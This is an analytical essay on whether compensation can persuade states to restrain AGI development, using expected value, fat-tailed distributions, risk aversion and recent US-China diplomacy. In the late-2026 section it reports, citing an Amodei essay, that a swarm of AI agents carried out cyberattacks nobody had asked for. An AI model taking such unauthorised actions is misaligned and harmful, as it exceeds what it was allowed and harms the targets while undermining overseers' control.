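# Fat-tailed AGI payoffs and whether finite compensation can buy restraint

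## What would a state give up, and what could it be offered?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Some governments and companies are racing towards more capable AI, while others, including a few people who run those companies, want the race to slow down. One way to slow it is restraint, which means that a state stops developing AI beyond an agreed level and lets other states verify that it complies. The state would give up its chance at the wealth and military power that AGI might bring, so a deal may have to include compensation. No compensation seems large enough for a state that believes the first country to build AGI will gain almost without limit. Whether that is so depends on how the state weighs gambles and on what other states can offer.

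The two basic forms of compensation are transfers and shares. A transfer is a payment, in money or goods, whose size does not depend on how valuable AGI turns out to be. A share is a claim on a fixed fraction of that value. A songwriter faces the same choice between selling a song for a flat fee and keeping a royalty. The fee is safe, while the royalty is worth very little unless the song becomes a hit, and then it is worth far more than any fee the publisher would have paid.

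A state's reservation price is the smallest compensation it would accept for restraint. House sellers also have a reservation price, the lowest offer they would take, and they usually don't disclose it.

### Averages and extremes

To see where a state's reservation price comes from, it helps to have three ideas from the theory of decisions under uncertainty.

Expected value is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If a raffle has 1,000 tickets and a single prize of $500, the expected value of a ticket is 50 cents. Someone who pays a dollar for a ticket loses 50 cents on average.

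Expected utility is the same kind of average, but of how much each payoff matters to the person choosing. Suppose a family has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing a $300,000 house to fire. The expected loss is $300 a year, but the family may sensibly pay more than that for insurance, perhaps $500, because losing the house would hurt more than a thousand times as much as losing $300.

A distribution has a fat tail when its extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. Adult height doesn't have one. Adding the tallest person alive to a room of a thousand people raises the average height by less than a millimetre. Book sales do have a fat tail. Suppose a publisher brings out a thousand novels, of which 999 sell 1,000 copies each and one sells ten million. The average is about 11,000 copies, which is far from what any of the books sold, and the bestseller accounts for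 about nine tenths of it.

Some tails are so fat that the average is infinite. If outcomes ten times as large are always ten times as rare, outcomes between 10 and 100 add as much to the average as outcomes between 1 and 10, outcomes between 100 and 1,000 add the same amount again, and so on without end. If outcomes ten times as large were a hundred times as rare, each band would add only a tenth as much as the band below it, and the total would be finite. Whether the average is finite therefore depends on how fast the probabilities fall, and for AGI nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate that.

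The reservation price can now take a more exact form. Write R for the state's position if it restrains itself and receives nothing, and u for the function that measures how much a position matters to it. The reservation price T is the payment that solves

u(R + T) = expected utility of continuing to try for AGI.

The right-hand side covers every way the attempt might end, including failure and a rival's victory. Anything that improves the state's odds of winning or makes R worse raises T. R depends heavily on what everyone else has agreed to do.

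### Two kinds of deal

Universal restraint means that nobody builds AGI for the time being, while a single-builder deal lets one state or joint project build it and compensates the others for abstaining. People discussing "paying for restraint" can confuse the two, but the same state may demand very different compensation for each.

Under universal restraint, a laggard (a state behind in AI development) gives up its chance of winning but also escapes the larger chance that someone else wins. Its R is something like a continuation of the present world. If it thinks it is unlikely to win, it might agree for little or no compensation. In a single-builder deal, the laggard gives up the same chance of winning and also accepts that another country will have AGI if anyone does. Its R could then be much worse than the present, and it would want correspondingly more compensation. The position of the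 leader, the state ahead, is roughly the reverse. It gives up its lead under universal restraint, but in a single-builder deal it is the natural candidate to build AGI and therefore to pay the others.

The deals also differ in where compensation can come from. Universal restraint is meant to prevent AGI, so it produces no AGI gains to share. Compensation has to come from the existing economy or from political goods such as promises of protection. The parties could agree on how to divide the gains if they one day lift the restraint, but that is a promise about a later and different arrangement. A single-builder deal is meant to produce those gains, so the builder can pledge a fraction of them from the day of signing, though it can't hand any over until AGI arrives.

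### How governments describe the prize

Official statements treat AI as a contest with a prize, though more loosely than the argument about a priceless AGI requires. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. In American statements, the phrase therefore means AI in general, not the older sense of a machine far beyond human ability.

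The US government says on an official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that the country is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it. It says that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and security rewards. It describes the aim of the race as "global dominance" on a companion site, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*. This is winner-takes-most language, but the winner is the country with the largest ecosystem, which presumably means chips, data centres, models and customers. The first country to reach AGI could therefore still lose this race to one that reached it later.

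China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI was an important strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technology competition. The state news agency Xinhua repeated the line in July 2026, in an article that also appeared on a Beijing news portal as 千龙网's *习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理* (2026). Much of the rest of the article is about practical uses. Xi wants developers to put applications first, and the current five-year plan includes "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the rest of the economy. 央视新闻's *人工智能蓬勃兴起 锻造高质量发展新引擎* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster from the same week, focuses on steelmaking, crop spraying and robot deliveries. It puts China's core AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan and forecasts that AI-related industries will pass 10 trillion yuan, well over a trillion US dollars, by the end of the plan period in 2030.

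Neither Chinese article mentions AGI, and neither government claims in these texts that the gains have no limit. Officials may believe more than they publish. Still, a government that thinks of AI as a ten-trillion-yuan industry is putting a finite value on it, and a state would have to hold a much stronger belief than that to refuse every finite offer.

### Possible inducements

Most thinking about what to offer comes from a related debate about how to share the benefits of AI with countries that do not build it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines "benefit sharing" as attempts to bring the economic and social gains from AI to more countries, and sooner. It sorts the options by whether donors share the inputs to AI, the finished systems or the proceeds. The first four items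 below come from this scheme, and the last two come from elsewhere.

- Computing power and other inputs. Donors could subsidise cloud computing, train engineers, or pass on data and training methods. States could also pool computers, much as European states pool resources for particle physics at CERN.
- Access to models, through lower prices in poorer countries, export finance or openly released systems.
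- Money. Companies could pledge profits above some threshold, and governments could increase development aid out of AI-driven growth.
- Equity: a fund would hold stakes in AI companies and pay dividends to other countries.
- Security guarantees, such as a promise to defend a state that abstains, or never to use AGI against it.
- A say in decisions about how the builder develops AGI and what it does with it.

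A cash grant is a transfer. Equity and profit pledges come closest to a share, because their value rises and falls with the success of AI. The last two items fit neither description well. They affect a state's power and safety, and are hard to value in money. Dennis and colleagues want low- and middle-income countries to help make decisions about AI governance, but they recommend this as a next step and do not include it among the things to share.

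Restraint is a minor theme in this work. Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of the report, which has the same title, gives two geopolitical reasons for sharing that come close to it. A leading state could make access to AI conditional on a country's joining common safety standards. It could also calm a race by making losing seem less damaging. In the terms used above, a credible promise to share raises R for the losers, and so reduces the compensation they would need to abstain.

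The same researchers list obstacles, some of which are more serious when the aim is to buy restraint. Sharing may be redundant, because people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times and advanced models have been getting cheaper to use. An inducement is worth only what it adds beyond what the recipient would have got anyway. They also warn that sharing inputs spreads technology with military as well as civilian uses. Chips have a further drawback when offered in exchange for restraint, since a state would need them to break the deal. Money leaves the recipient the most freedom, but it does little for a country that wants to take part in building AI itself. Access to someone else's systems can create a dependence that the supplier may later exploit.

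A subsidised subscription is unlikely to persuade the states already at the frontier of AI, whose restraint would matter most. The report identified these in January 2025 as primarily the United States and China. Much of the report concerns low- and middle-income countries that have no prospect of building frontier AI.

The United States and China already share AI with other countries for their own reasons. The US government advertises the export of its "full technology stack", from chips to standards, to allies and partners. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and runs a capacity-building plan, and Xi has spoken of helping Global South countries strengthen their technology. In the official descriptions of these efforts, neither country asks recipients to refrain from building anything.

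### The situation in late 2026

Calls to slow AI development grew louder in 2026, and some came from inside the industry. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The essay proposes three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones where possible, paying close attention to verification.

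Pacing is weaker than restraint as defined above. Amodei explains that it does not mean halting training or technical progress, so it sets no fixed ceiling. Amodei also argues that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. That may make the idea tolerable in Washington, but Beijing could reasonably ask what it would receive for slowing down under an arrangement that kept the United States ahead.

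During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the US and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "SI" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

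On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described what the dialogue would cover. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists sharing methods for testing models and the direct alert channel. Neither side committed to slowing AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They reached a narrower understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Bessent announced it the next day, in remarks reported by Reuters and published in AsiaOne's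 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The Reuters report covers military AI, chips and tariffs, but does not mention payment for restraint. This omission is only weak evidence about what diplomats may discuss in private. But a payment for restraint requires a promise of restraint, and the public terms of the dialogue include none.

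Access to advanced AI chips is the inducement that Washington most obviously controls, but in the week of the summit the US Commerce Department tightened China's access, including to chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent added that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, as it tries to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If Chinese buyers hold back even from the chips on offer, a promise of more such chips may be worth less to Beijing than Americans suppose. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unresolved issues include a tariff truce and proposed duty cuts on some $30 billion of each country's imports from the other.

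## Why might no finite payment be enough?

Even if Washington and Beijing began to bargain over a payment for restraint, there is an argument that no payment would be large enough. Suppose a state has a probability p of building AGI first, and that doing so would add V to its income. If the state judges gambles by their expected value, it won't give up its chance for less than p times V. This minimum payment grows in proportion to V, so if V has no limit, no finite payment would be enough.

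Suppose a state with an income of 100 has a 10% chance of raising it to 10,000 by racing, and otherwise keeps the 100. Its average income from racing is 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 1,090. Restraint leaves it with 100 plus whatever others pay, so it asks for 990, almost ten times its income. It asks for 9,990 if winning would bring 100,000, and 99,990 if winning would bring a million. In all three cases, the state has a 90% chance of ending up with 100 if it races.

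These prices are all finite. The conclusion that no payment will do requires stronger premises:

1. By staying in the race, the state keeps some chance, however small, of being first to AGI.
2. The gain from being first is uncertain and has no upper limit, and very large gains are likely enough to make the average gain infinite.
3. The state ranks its options by expected value.
4. Restraint would leave the state with its present position plus a payment of fixed size, both of them finite.

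Therefore, whatever the payment, the state prefers to race.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is the most demanding, and people can easily mistake it for a weaker claim that many would accept, that nobody can name a ceiling on the gains from AGI. A gain with no ceiling can still have a finite average if the largest gains are rare enough. For an example of gains with no clear ceiling, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the states signing an agreement expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. An economy that grows by 10% a year instead of 3% is about seven times as large after 30 years as it would otherwise have been, and about fifty times after 60. That ratio has no ceiling while the faster growth lasts.

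A formal model by Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes close to this argument. Two states that care only about expected value compete to deploy AGI, which is worth V if it turns out to be safe. The second state to deploy gets a fraction S of that value, and Tan expects S to be close to zero because AGI would improve itself and give its owner dominance in every field. If π is the chance that AGI is safe and I is the cost of building it, going first is better than going second by (1 − 2S)πV − I. A state would have to be paid at least that much to let its rival go first, and the amount grows without limit as V grows. Because Tan assumes that S is near zero, the model isn't evidence that a real race would be winner-takes-all.

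The argument also has a political version, in which countries compete for rank. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow AI under a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

### How an average can be infinite

The standard example of an infinite average is a coin game that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli devised, in a more complicated version, in 1713. A bank flips a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays the player $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the expected value is

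1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

The game's expected payoff is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value should pay any finite fee to play, even though three players in four will win $4 or less. Philosophers call this the St Petersburg paradox, after the city whose academy published Daniel Bernoulli's analysis of it in 1738.

*The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports an argument by Alan Hájek and Harris Nover that does not rely on infinite expected value, and so avoids the obvious objection that the problem lies in the infinity. Suppose the bank stops the game after ten flips and pays nothing if heads has not come up. That game is worth $10. A game that stops after 991 flips is worth $991, and the full game is at least as good as either. So for any price, some shorter, finite game is worth more. The same reasoning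 works for a state. To turn down 990, or 990 billion, it needs only to believe in a large enough finite prize.

Economists and statisticians usually describe fat tails with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a gain larger than x is

(θ / x)^α

for every x above a minimum θ. The number α, called the tail exponent, sets how fast the probabilities fall: it is 1 when gains ten times as large are ten times as rare. The average is αθ / (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less.

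In the running example, suppose that winning brings an income drawn from a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 10,000. The state still has a 10% chance of winning, and its price depends on the exponent as follows.

| Tail exponent | Average income after a win | Price of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 1,990 |
| 1.5 | 30,000 | 2,990 |
| 1.1 | 110,000 | 10,990 |
| 1.01 | 1,010,000 | 100,990 |
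| 1 or less | infinite | no finite price |

The median win, which half of all wins exceed, changes little down the table, from about 14,000 when the exponent is 2 to 20,000 when it is 1. Two advisers could agree on the probable size of a win and the chance of winning, and still disagree about the price by an arbitrarily large factor.

The world's money is finite, so every actual loss or gain is too, but *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) argues that models with an infinite average often fit the data better than the alternatives. It lists estimated exponents below 1 for the costs of nuclear accidents and cyberattacks, and for the financial returns from some technological innovations. But *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1996) found that university patent royalties, drug revenues and returns on technology start-ups were closer to a log-normal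 distribution than to a Pareto. A log-normal distribution is also very lopsided, but its average is always finite.

More data of this kind would not establish whether the average payoff from AGI is infinite. The two distributions differ most in their far tails, where there are few observations or none, and any actual sample has a finite average whatever process produced it. States that believe the average is infinite and states that rule this out are both extrapolating well beyond any recorded innovation, though the latter can at least point out that the world's resources are limited.

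### Infinite prices and unaffordable prices

A payer with an income of 300 can't pay a finite price of 990, and nobody, however rich, could pay an infinite one. In both cases the state refuses every offer it receives, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether its price is finite.

A finite price changes with the state's circumstances, but an infinite one doesn't. If the state's chance of winning falls from 10% to 5%, its price in the example falls from 990 to 495. If the average gain is infinite, the price stays the same, because half of an infinite amount is still infinite. Even a state that thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that gains could be unlimited would have an infinite price, as long as it gave that chance full weight. (Whether it should is the problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging.) Likewise, a rival could lower a finite price by slowing the state's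 AI development, but not an infinite one.

Any ceiling on the gains, however high, makes the price finite. A St Petersburg bank that could pay out at most $70 trillion would have to stop after 46 flips, and the game would be worth about $46. In the Pareto example with an exponent of 1, a ceiling of a million times the smallest win gives a price of about 14,800, and raising the ceiling another thousandfold increases the price by less than half. With an exponent of 0.5, however, the first ceiling gives a price of about two million, and the higher one gives more than thirty times that. Chen and Wang warn that bounding an infinite-mean model can give varying or even misleading results, and a government that chose its ceiling arbitrarily would likewise be setting its price arbitrarily.

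An infinite price is also odd because every possible outcome of the coin game, like every outcome of a race to AGI, is finite. A state that turned down every finite offer would know in advance that its winnings would be smaller than some of the sums it would refuse. The encyclopedia entry quotes Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, who conclude that the coin game is worth more than any finite amount of money but less than something of infinite worth, so no bid is the right price.

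### What else the argument assumes

The four premises contain several further assumptions. The table below relaxes them one at a time, with the rest of the running example unchanged. The last column covers a state that believes the average gain is infinite.

| Assumption | How it might fail | Price in the example (otherwise 990) | Price if the average gain is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value never levels off | The state doesn't care about income above 1,000 | 90 | Finite |
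| The winner keeps the gains | Four fifths of the gains go to others | 198 | Infinite, unless there is a ceiling on what the winner keeps |
| Small probabilities count in full | The state ignores chances below one in a thousand | 990 | Finite |
| The claimed prize is credible | The true gain is a tenth of what the state claims | 99 | Finite, if the true average is |
| Racing carries no catastrophic loss | There is a 10% chance that racing leaves everyone with nothing | 881 | Infinite, unless the possible losses are unlimited too |
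| Compensation is a fixed sum | The payment rises with the value of AGI | Depends on the terms | Part of the gains might be enough |
| The alternative to racing is today's position | A rival's victory would cut the state's income to 40 | 936 or 996 | Infinite |

The last row gives a price for each kind of deal. In both cases, a state that races and loses now ends up with 40, so racing is worth 1,036 on average. Under universal restraint the state would keep 100, so it asks for 936. Under a single-builder deal the state would be left with 40, so it asks for 996.

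Changing only the losses barely affects the price, because this state has only 100 to lose and stands to gain 9,900. A 10% risk of catastrophe would bring the price down to zero only if the state regarded catastrophe as equivalent to an income of minus 8,810. That isn't absurd if catastrophe means the death of its population, but such a loss can't be measured on a scale of income.

The size of the prize also explains why published models disagree about whether danger deters racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on chips that could verify or enforce AI agreements, includes a simple calculation in which winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power and a state that breaks the agreement first has at most a 75% chance of winning. With those numbers, a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides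 in the agreement. If winning were worth a hundred times as much as the present balance, as in the running example, the same risk would be far too small to deter either side.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium can serve both states' interests if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the benefit of winning. They measure the harm as a multiple of that benefit. If the benefit (V) grew and the harm did not, the multiple would shrink and both states would go back to racing.

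In Tan's model, catastrophe doesn't deter any state from building AGI, however bad it is, because it hurts the state that goes second as much as the one that goes first. It therefore cancels out of the choice between going first and going second. This depends on the rival building AGI anyway, as in an uncontrolled race or a single-builder deal. If every state holds back, they avoid the catastrophe, so it no longer cancels out. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models such a mutual pause and finds that both countries gain from lower catastrophe risk and lower development costs, although each would still like to advance in secret. A country in this position might accept restraint without compensation, or even pay towards it. However, Gan assumes the national payoffs, and they include no unlimited prize.

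### Would the payer's gain grow as well?

One reply is that a larger V may raise what the buyer is willing to pay as well as what the seller demands. If AGI is worth an enormous amount to the state that abstains, it is presumably worth as much to the buyer, the state that goes ahead.

A leader now joins the running example, with an income of 300 and a 50% chance of winning the same gain of 9,900. If the laggard abstains and its whole 10% chance passes to the leader, the leader's chance rises to 60%. That increase is worth 990 to the leader, exactly what the laggard asks for. More generally, if the leader's chance rises by d, it will pay up to d times V, and the laggard wants p times V. V appears on both sides, so there is room for a bargain only if d is at least p.

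When d equals p, the two states gain from the trade only what they save by not racing each other. If the leader saves 200 in development costs and accident risk, it would pay up to 1,190, and any payment between 990 and 1,190 would be acceptable to both. The range of acceptable payments is wider if an unchallenged builder would earn more than two competing builders could earn between them. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described the commercial version in 1982. As Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) summarise it, a monopolist will patent a technology it never intends to use if that costs less than the profit it protects by keeping a rival out.

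A third competitor makes a bargain harder. If it picks up four of the laggard's ten percentage points, the laggard loses 990 by holding back but the leader gains only 594. The leader then needs at least 396 in other savings to make up the difference. When V is ten times as large, the shortfall grows to 3,960, so in this case a larger prize makes the bargain less likely.

The buyer's income also limits what it can pay, while nothing similar limits what a seller can demand. The leader would give 990 for the laggard's restraint, but its income is only 300. Borrowing can't close the gap in this example, because the two states together produce only 400 and no lender can hand over goods that don't exist yet. Printing money wouldn't help either. Richard Jeffrey made a similar point about the coin game: if a treasury paid the winner with a new billion-billion-dollar bill, the resulting inflation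 would wipe out most of the prize's value.

The leader could instead promise to pay after it wins. Jeffrey also objected that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, since no bank has unlimited funds. But according to the encyclopedia entry, the bank needs only a credible promise to find the money once it knows what it owes. Because the leader wins 60% of the time, it has to promise 1,650 for the promise to be worth 990, and it can afford the 1,650 out of an income of 10,200. The payment is a sixth of the gain however large the gain is, so if nobody knows V in advance, the leader would naturally promise a share of the gain.

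The outcome then depends on whether the promise is binding. *Side-payments and the costs of conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) studies a game in which one player can pay another to avoid a costly contest. In theory, binding offers always prevent the contest, but if offers are non-binding, the first player offers nothing and the contest goes ahead. In laboratory experiments, binding offers did reduce conflict, but 30% of the people who received one turned it down. A deal can therefore fail even when one side can afford the payment and is bound to make it.

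If the average gain is infinite, d times V and p times V are both infinite, so comparing them gives no answer. The leader would then pay any finite sum, but the laggard would not accept any finite sum. If V has a ceiling, however high, the calculation works as before.

Universal restraint gives the payer much less to gain. The leader has to give up its own 50% chance, which is worth 4,950, and without AGI there is no payoff from which to pay anyone. In return, it no longer risks the laggard winning, but it could lose at most the 300 it already has if that happened. So the leader would also need to be paid to stop, and neither state has enough money to pay the other. Both might still prefer a pause because they fear catastrophe, as in Gan's model. But their gain from avoiding catastrophe depends on how likely and how bad it would be, and doesn't grow just because the prize does. If V is large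 enough and the feared loss stays the same, neither state will stop.

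## Do ever larger gains from AGI keep adding value for a state?

The prices worked out so far mostly assume that a state values gains in proportion to their size, so that a prize of a million is worth ten times as much as a prize of 100,000. For most people, though, each extra unit of income matters less than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal value. A $10,000 bonus can matter a lot to someone who earns $20,000 a year, while a billionaire may not notice it. If the same is true of states, a state could expect an enormous prize and still have a modest price for restraint.

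Economists usually model it with a function that has constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or u(c) = ln c when γ = 1.

Here c is income and γ (gamma) is the risk-aversion coefficient, which sets how fast extra income loses value. When income doubles, the value of one more unit stays the same if γ is 0, halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2. Risk aversion is "relative" when the chooser judges stakes as fractions of income, so a state with an income of 100 and one with an income of 1,000 would accept the same odds when gambling a tenth of their income.

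### The price when extra income loses value

The state in the running example has an income of 100 and, if it races, a 10% chance of raising it to 10,000. The certainty equivalent of this gamble is the sure income that the state would value as much as the gamble, and the price of restraint is the certainty equivalent minus 100. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the certainty equivalent is about 158, so the price is about 58, compared with 990 for a state that cares only about its average income. The next table gives the price for other values of γ and for larger prizes.

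| γ | Income after a win: 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 9,990 | 99,990 | No finite price |
| 0.5 | 261 | 1,550 | 11,781 | No finite price |
| 1 | 58 | 100 | 151 | No finite price |
| 2 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

In the last two rows the size of the prize hardly matters. When γ is 2, the utility function is simply −1/c. Write y for present income, W for income after a win, p for the chance of winning and T for the price. The state is indifferent when

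−1/(y + T) = −p/W − (1 − p)/y.

As W grows, p/W shrinks towards zero, and the equation approaches y + T = y/(1 − p). The price therefore never exceeds

T = y × p/(1 − p),

which is 100 × 0.1/0.9, or 11.1, in the example. The reason is that −1/c can never rise above zero. For this state, going from an income of 100 to an infinite income is a gain of 0.01, exactly as large as the loss from falling to 50. It would not accept an even chance of losing half its income for any prize whatever.

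Every γ above 1 gives such a ceiling, but it can be too high to be useful. The ceiling is 187 when γ is 1.1 and almost four million when γ is 1.01. The ceiling also rises with the state's chance of winning. When γ is 2, it equals the state's income if the chance of winning is 50%, and nine times that income if the chance is 90%.

Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so the price, y × ((W/y)^p − 1), keeps rising as the prize grows, but very slowly. In the example, every tenfold increase in the prize multiplies the certainty equivalent by about 1.26. Winning would have to raise the state's income to about 2.4 trillion, or 24 billion times its present level, to bring the price back to 990.

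Logarithmic utility gives a finite price for some prizes whose average is infinite. If the income after a win follows the earlier Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1, the average is infinite but the price is about 75. With an exponent of 0.5, the price is about 94. Daniel Bernoulli used logarithmic utility in essentially this way to deal with the St Petersburg game. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the game's payoffs can be raised until their average logarithm is infinite as well. A state with logarithmic utility that believed in such a prize would again refuse every finite offer, while a state with γ at 2 would still settle for 11.1.

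The leader can afford these prices. If its γ is also 2, it would pay up to 58 of its present income of 300 to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and the laggard asks for only 11. The laggard still cannot afford to buy the leader's restraint, because the leader would ask for about 283, nearly three times the laggard's income.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The same curve matters even more when the gamble includes human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how much of that risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. His model has a single planner who wants the best outcome for everyone alive, and it has no rival states.

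In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the planner decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Jones tries chances of 1% and 2%, and says both figures are made up. Weighing growth against death requires putting a value on being alive. American policymakers value a year of life at around $250,000, while average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so Jones sets a year of life at six times a year's consumption.

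The planner should therefore keep running the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that ratio is 10. People initially value a year of life at 6 times their annual consumption, so the planner should continue until they are rich enough to value it at 10 times.

How rich people must be before the planner stops depends on γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption has to grow 55-fold to raise that value from 6 to 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the value rises linearly with consumption, so consumption has to grow by only 57%. The planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4% risk of extinction. When γ is 3, consumption has to grow by 27%,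 and the risk is 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never turns the AI on for any of the values of γ considered here. With logarithmic utility, doubling the risk reduces the time the planner runs the AI from 40 years to zero. A government could hardly base a policy on this result, because nobody knows the yearly risk to within a factor of two.

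In the paper's other version, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and growth without AI is 2%. Jones calculates the largest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile. In some cases AI raises growth to 10%, and in others it makes consumption infinite immediately. In some cases it also halves the death rate, which in the model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
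|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The second column of percentages most closely matches the argument about a priceless AGI. With a γ of 2, even infinite consumption justifies no more than a 7% risk of extinction. In Jones's calibration, if present consumption gives a utility of 6, the ceiling is 7, so unlimited wealth makes life only a sixth better than it is now. If utility is logarithmic or less curved, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

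Longer lives are the exception, because an extra century of life doesn't lose value the way a larger income does, and it is measured in the same units as the risk of death. In the model, only a person's total risk of death counts, whether it comes from cancer or AI. If the planner also gives much more weight to the future, the acceptable risk rises above 90%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this exception much further. If superintelligence would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of universal death was below 97%. Bostrom also applies the constant-relative-risk-aversion function to years of healthy life, with a γ of only 0.26, a value from health economics. In the same simple comparison, that lowers the acceptable risk only to about 93%. So cash may not be enough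 to buy restraint from a state that mainly wants AGI for its medicine. Cures are easier to share than military power, though, and a single-builder deal could include them, while under universal restraint nobody would have them.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development goes ahead, sets γ at 2 and estimates how much it would be worth spending on safety. In the baseline case, there is a one-time extinction risk of 1%, and spending could remove half of it. Even without counting future generations, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. The average over a wide range of assumptions is more than 8%, although the best level can be zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. If a verified agreement could achieve the same reduction in risk, a state with these preferences might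 pay for restraint as well as demand payment for it.

In a later talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) suggests that the gains themselves may be limited, because production depends on many tasks and the scarcest ones hold back the rest. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones expects growth to speed up greatly but gradually once AI can do nearly all of the tasks, and warns that harm from AI could come sooner.

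The function behind all of these results assumes that people's willingness to shift consumption between years also determines how much extinction risk humanity will accept, as Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They use the function too, but advise caution about the results. Jones also treats a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Many people would disagree, and they would accept less risk than the table shows.

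### Estimating a state's risk aversion

A negotiator would like to measure γ, since so much depends on whether it is above or below 1. Ordinary decisions are a misleading guide to it, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000. Suppose someone always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they are. If their only reason is that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so something other than the declining value of extra wealth must explain why people refuse the small bet, possibly a special dislike of losses.

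In the running example, suppose the state refuses an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 1.1. An analyst who attributed this refusal to the curve would infer a γ of about 9 and conclude that the state would give up its chance at AGI for 1.3. The state would probably reject an offer made on that basis. Routine caution over tariffs or budgets is therefore poor evidence that a state would accept a low price for restraint.

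O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, argues that many statements about risk-averse states have no definite meaning. Economists call an actor risk-averse if it prefers the average of a gamble to the gamble itself, but most foreign policy goals have no average. Money does, because adding a dollar to $2 is the same operation as adding a dollar to $5. Nobody can say whether the step from losing a war to the status quo is as large as the step from the status quo to winning. Some theorists have spaced such outcomes evenly. O'Neill replies that splitting "losing" into losing badly, losing and losing narrowly can then make the same government appear reckless instead of cautious.

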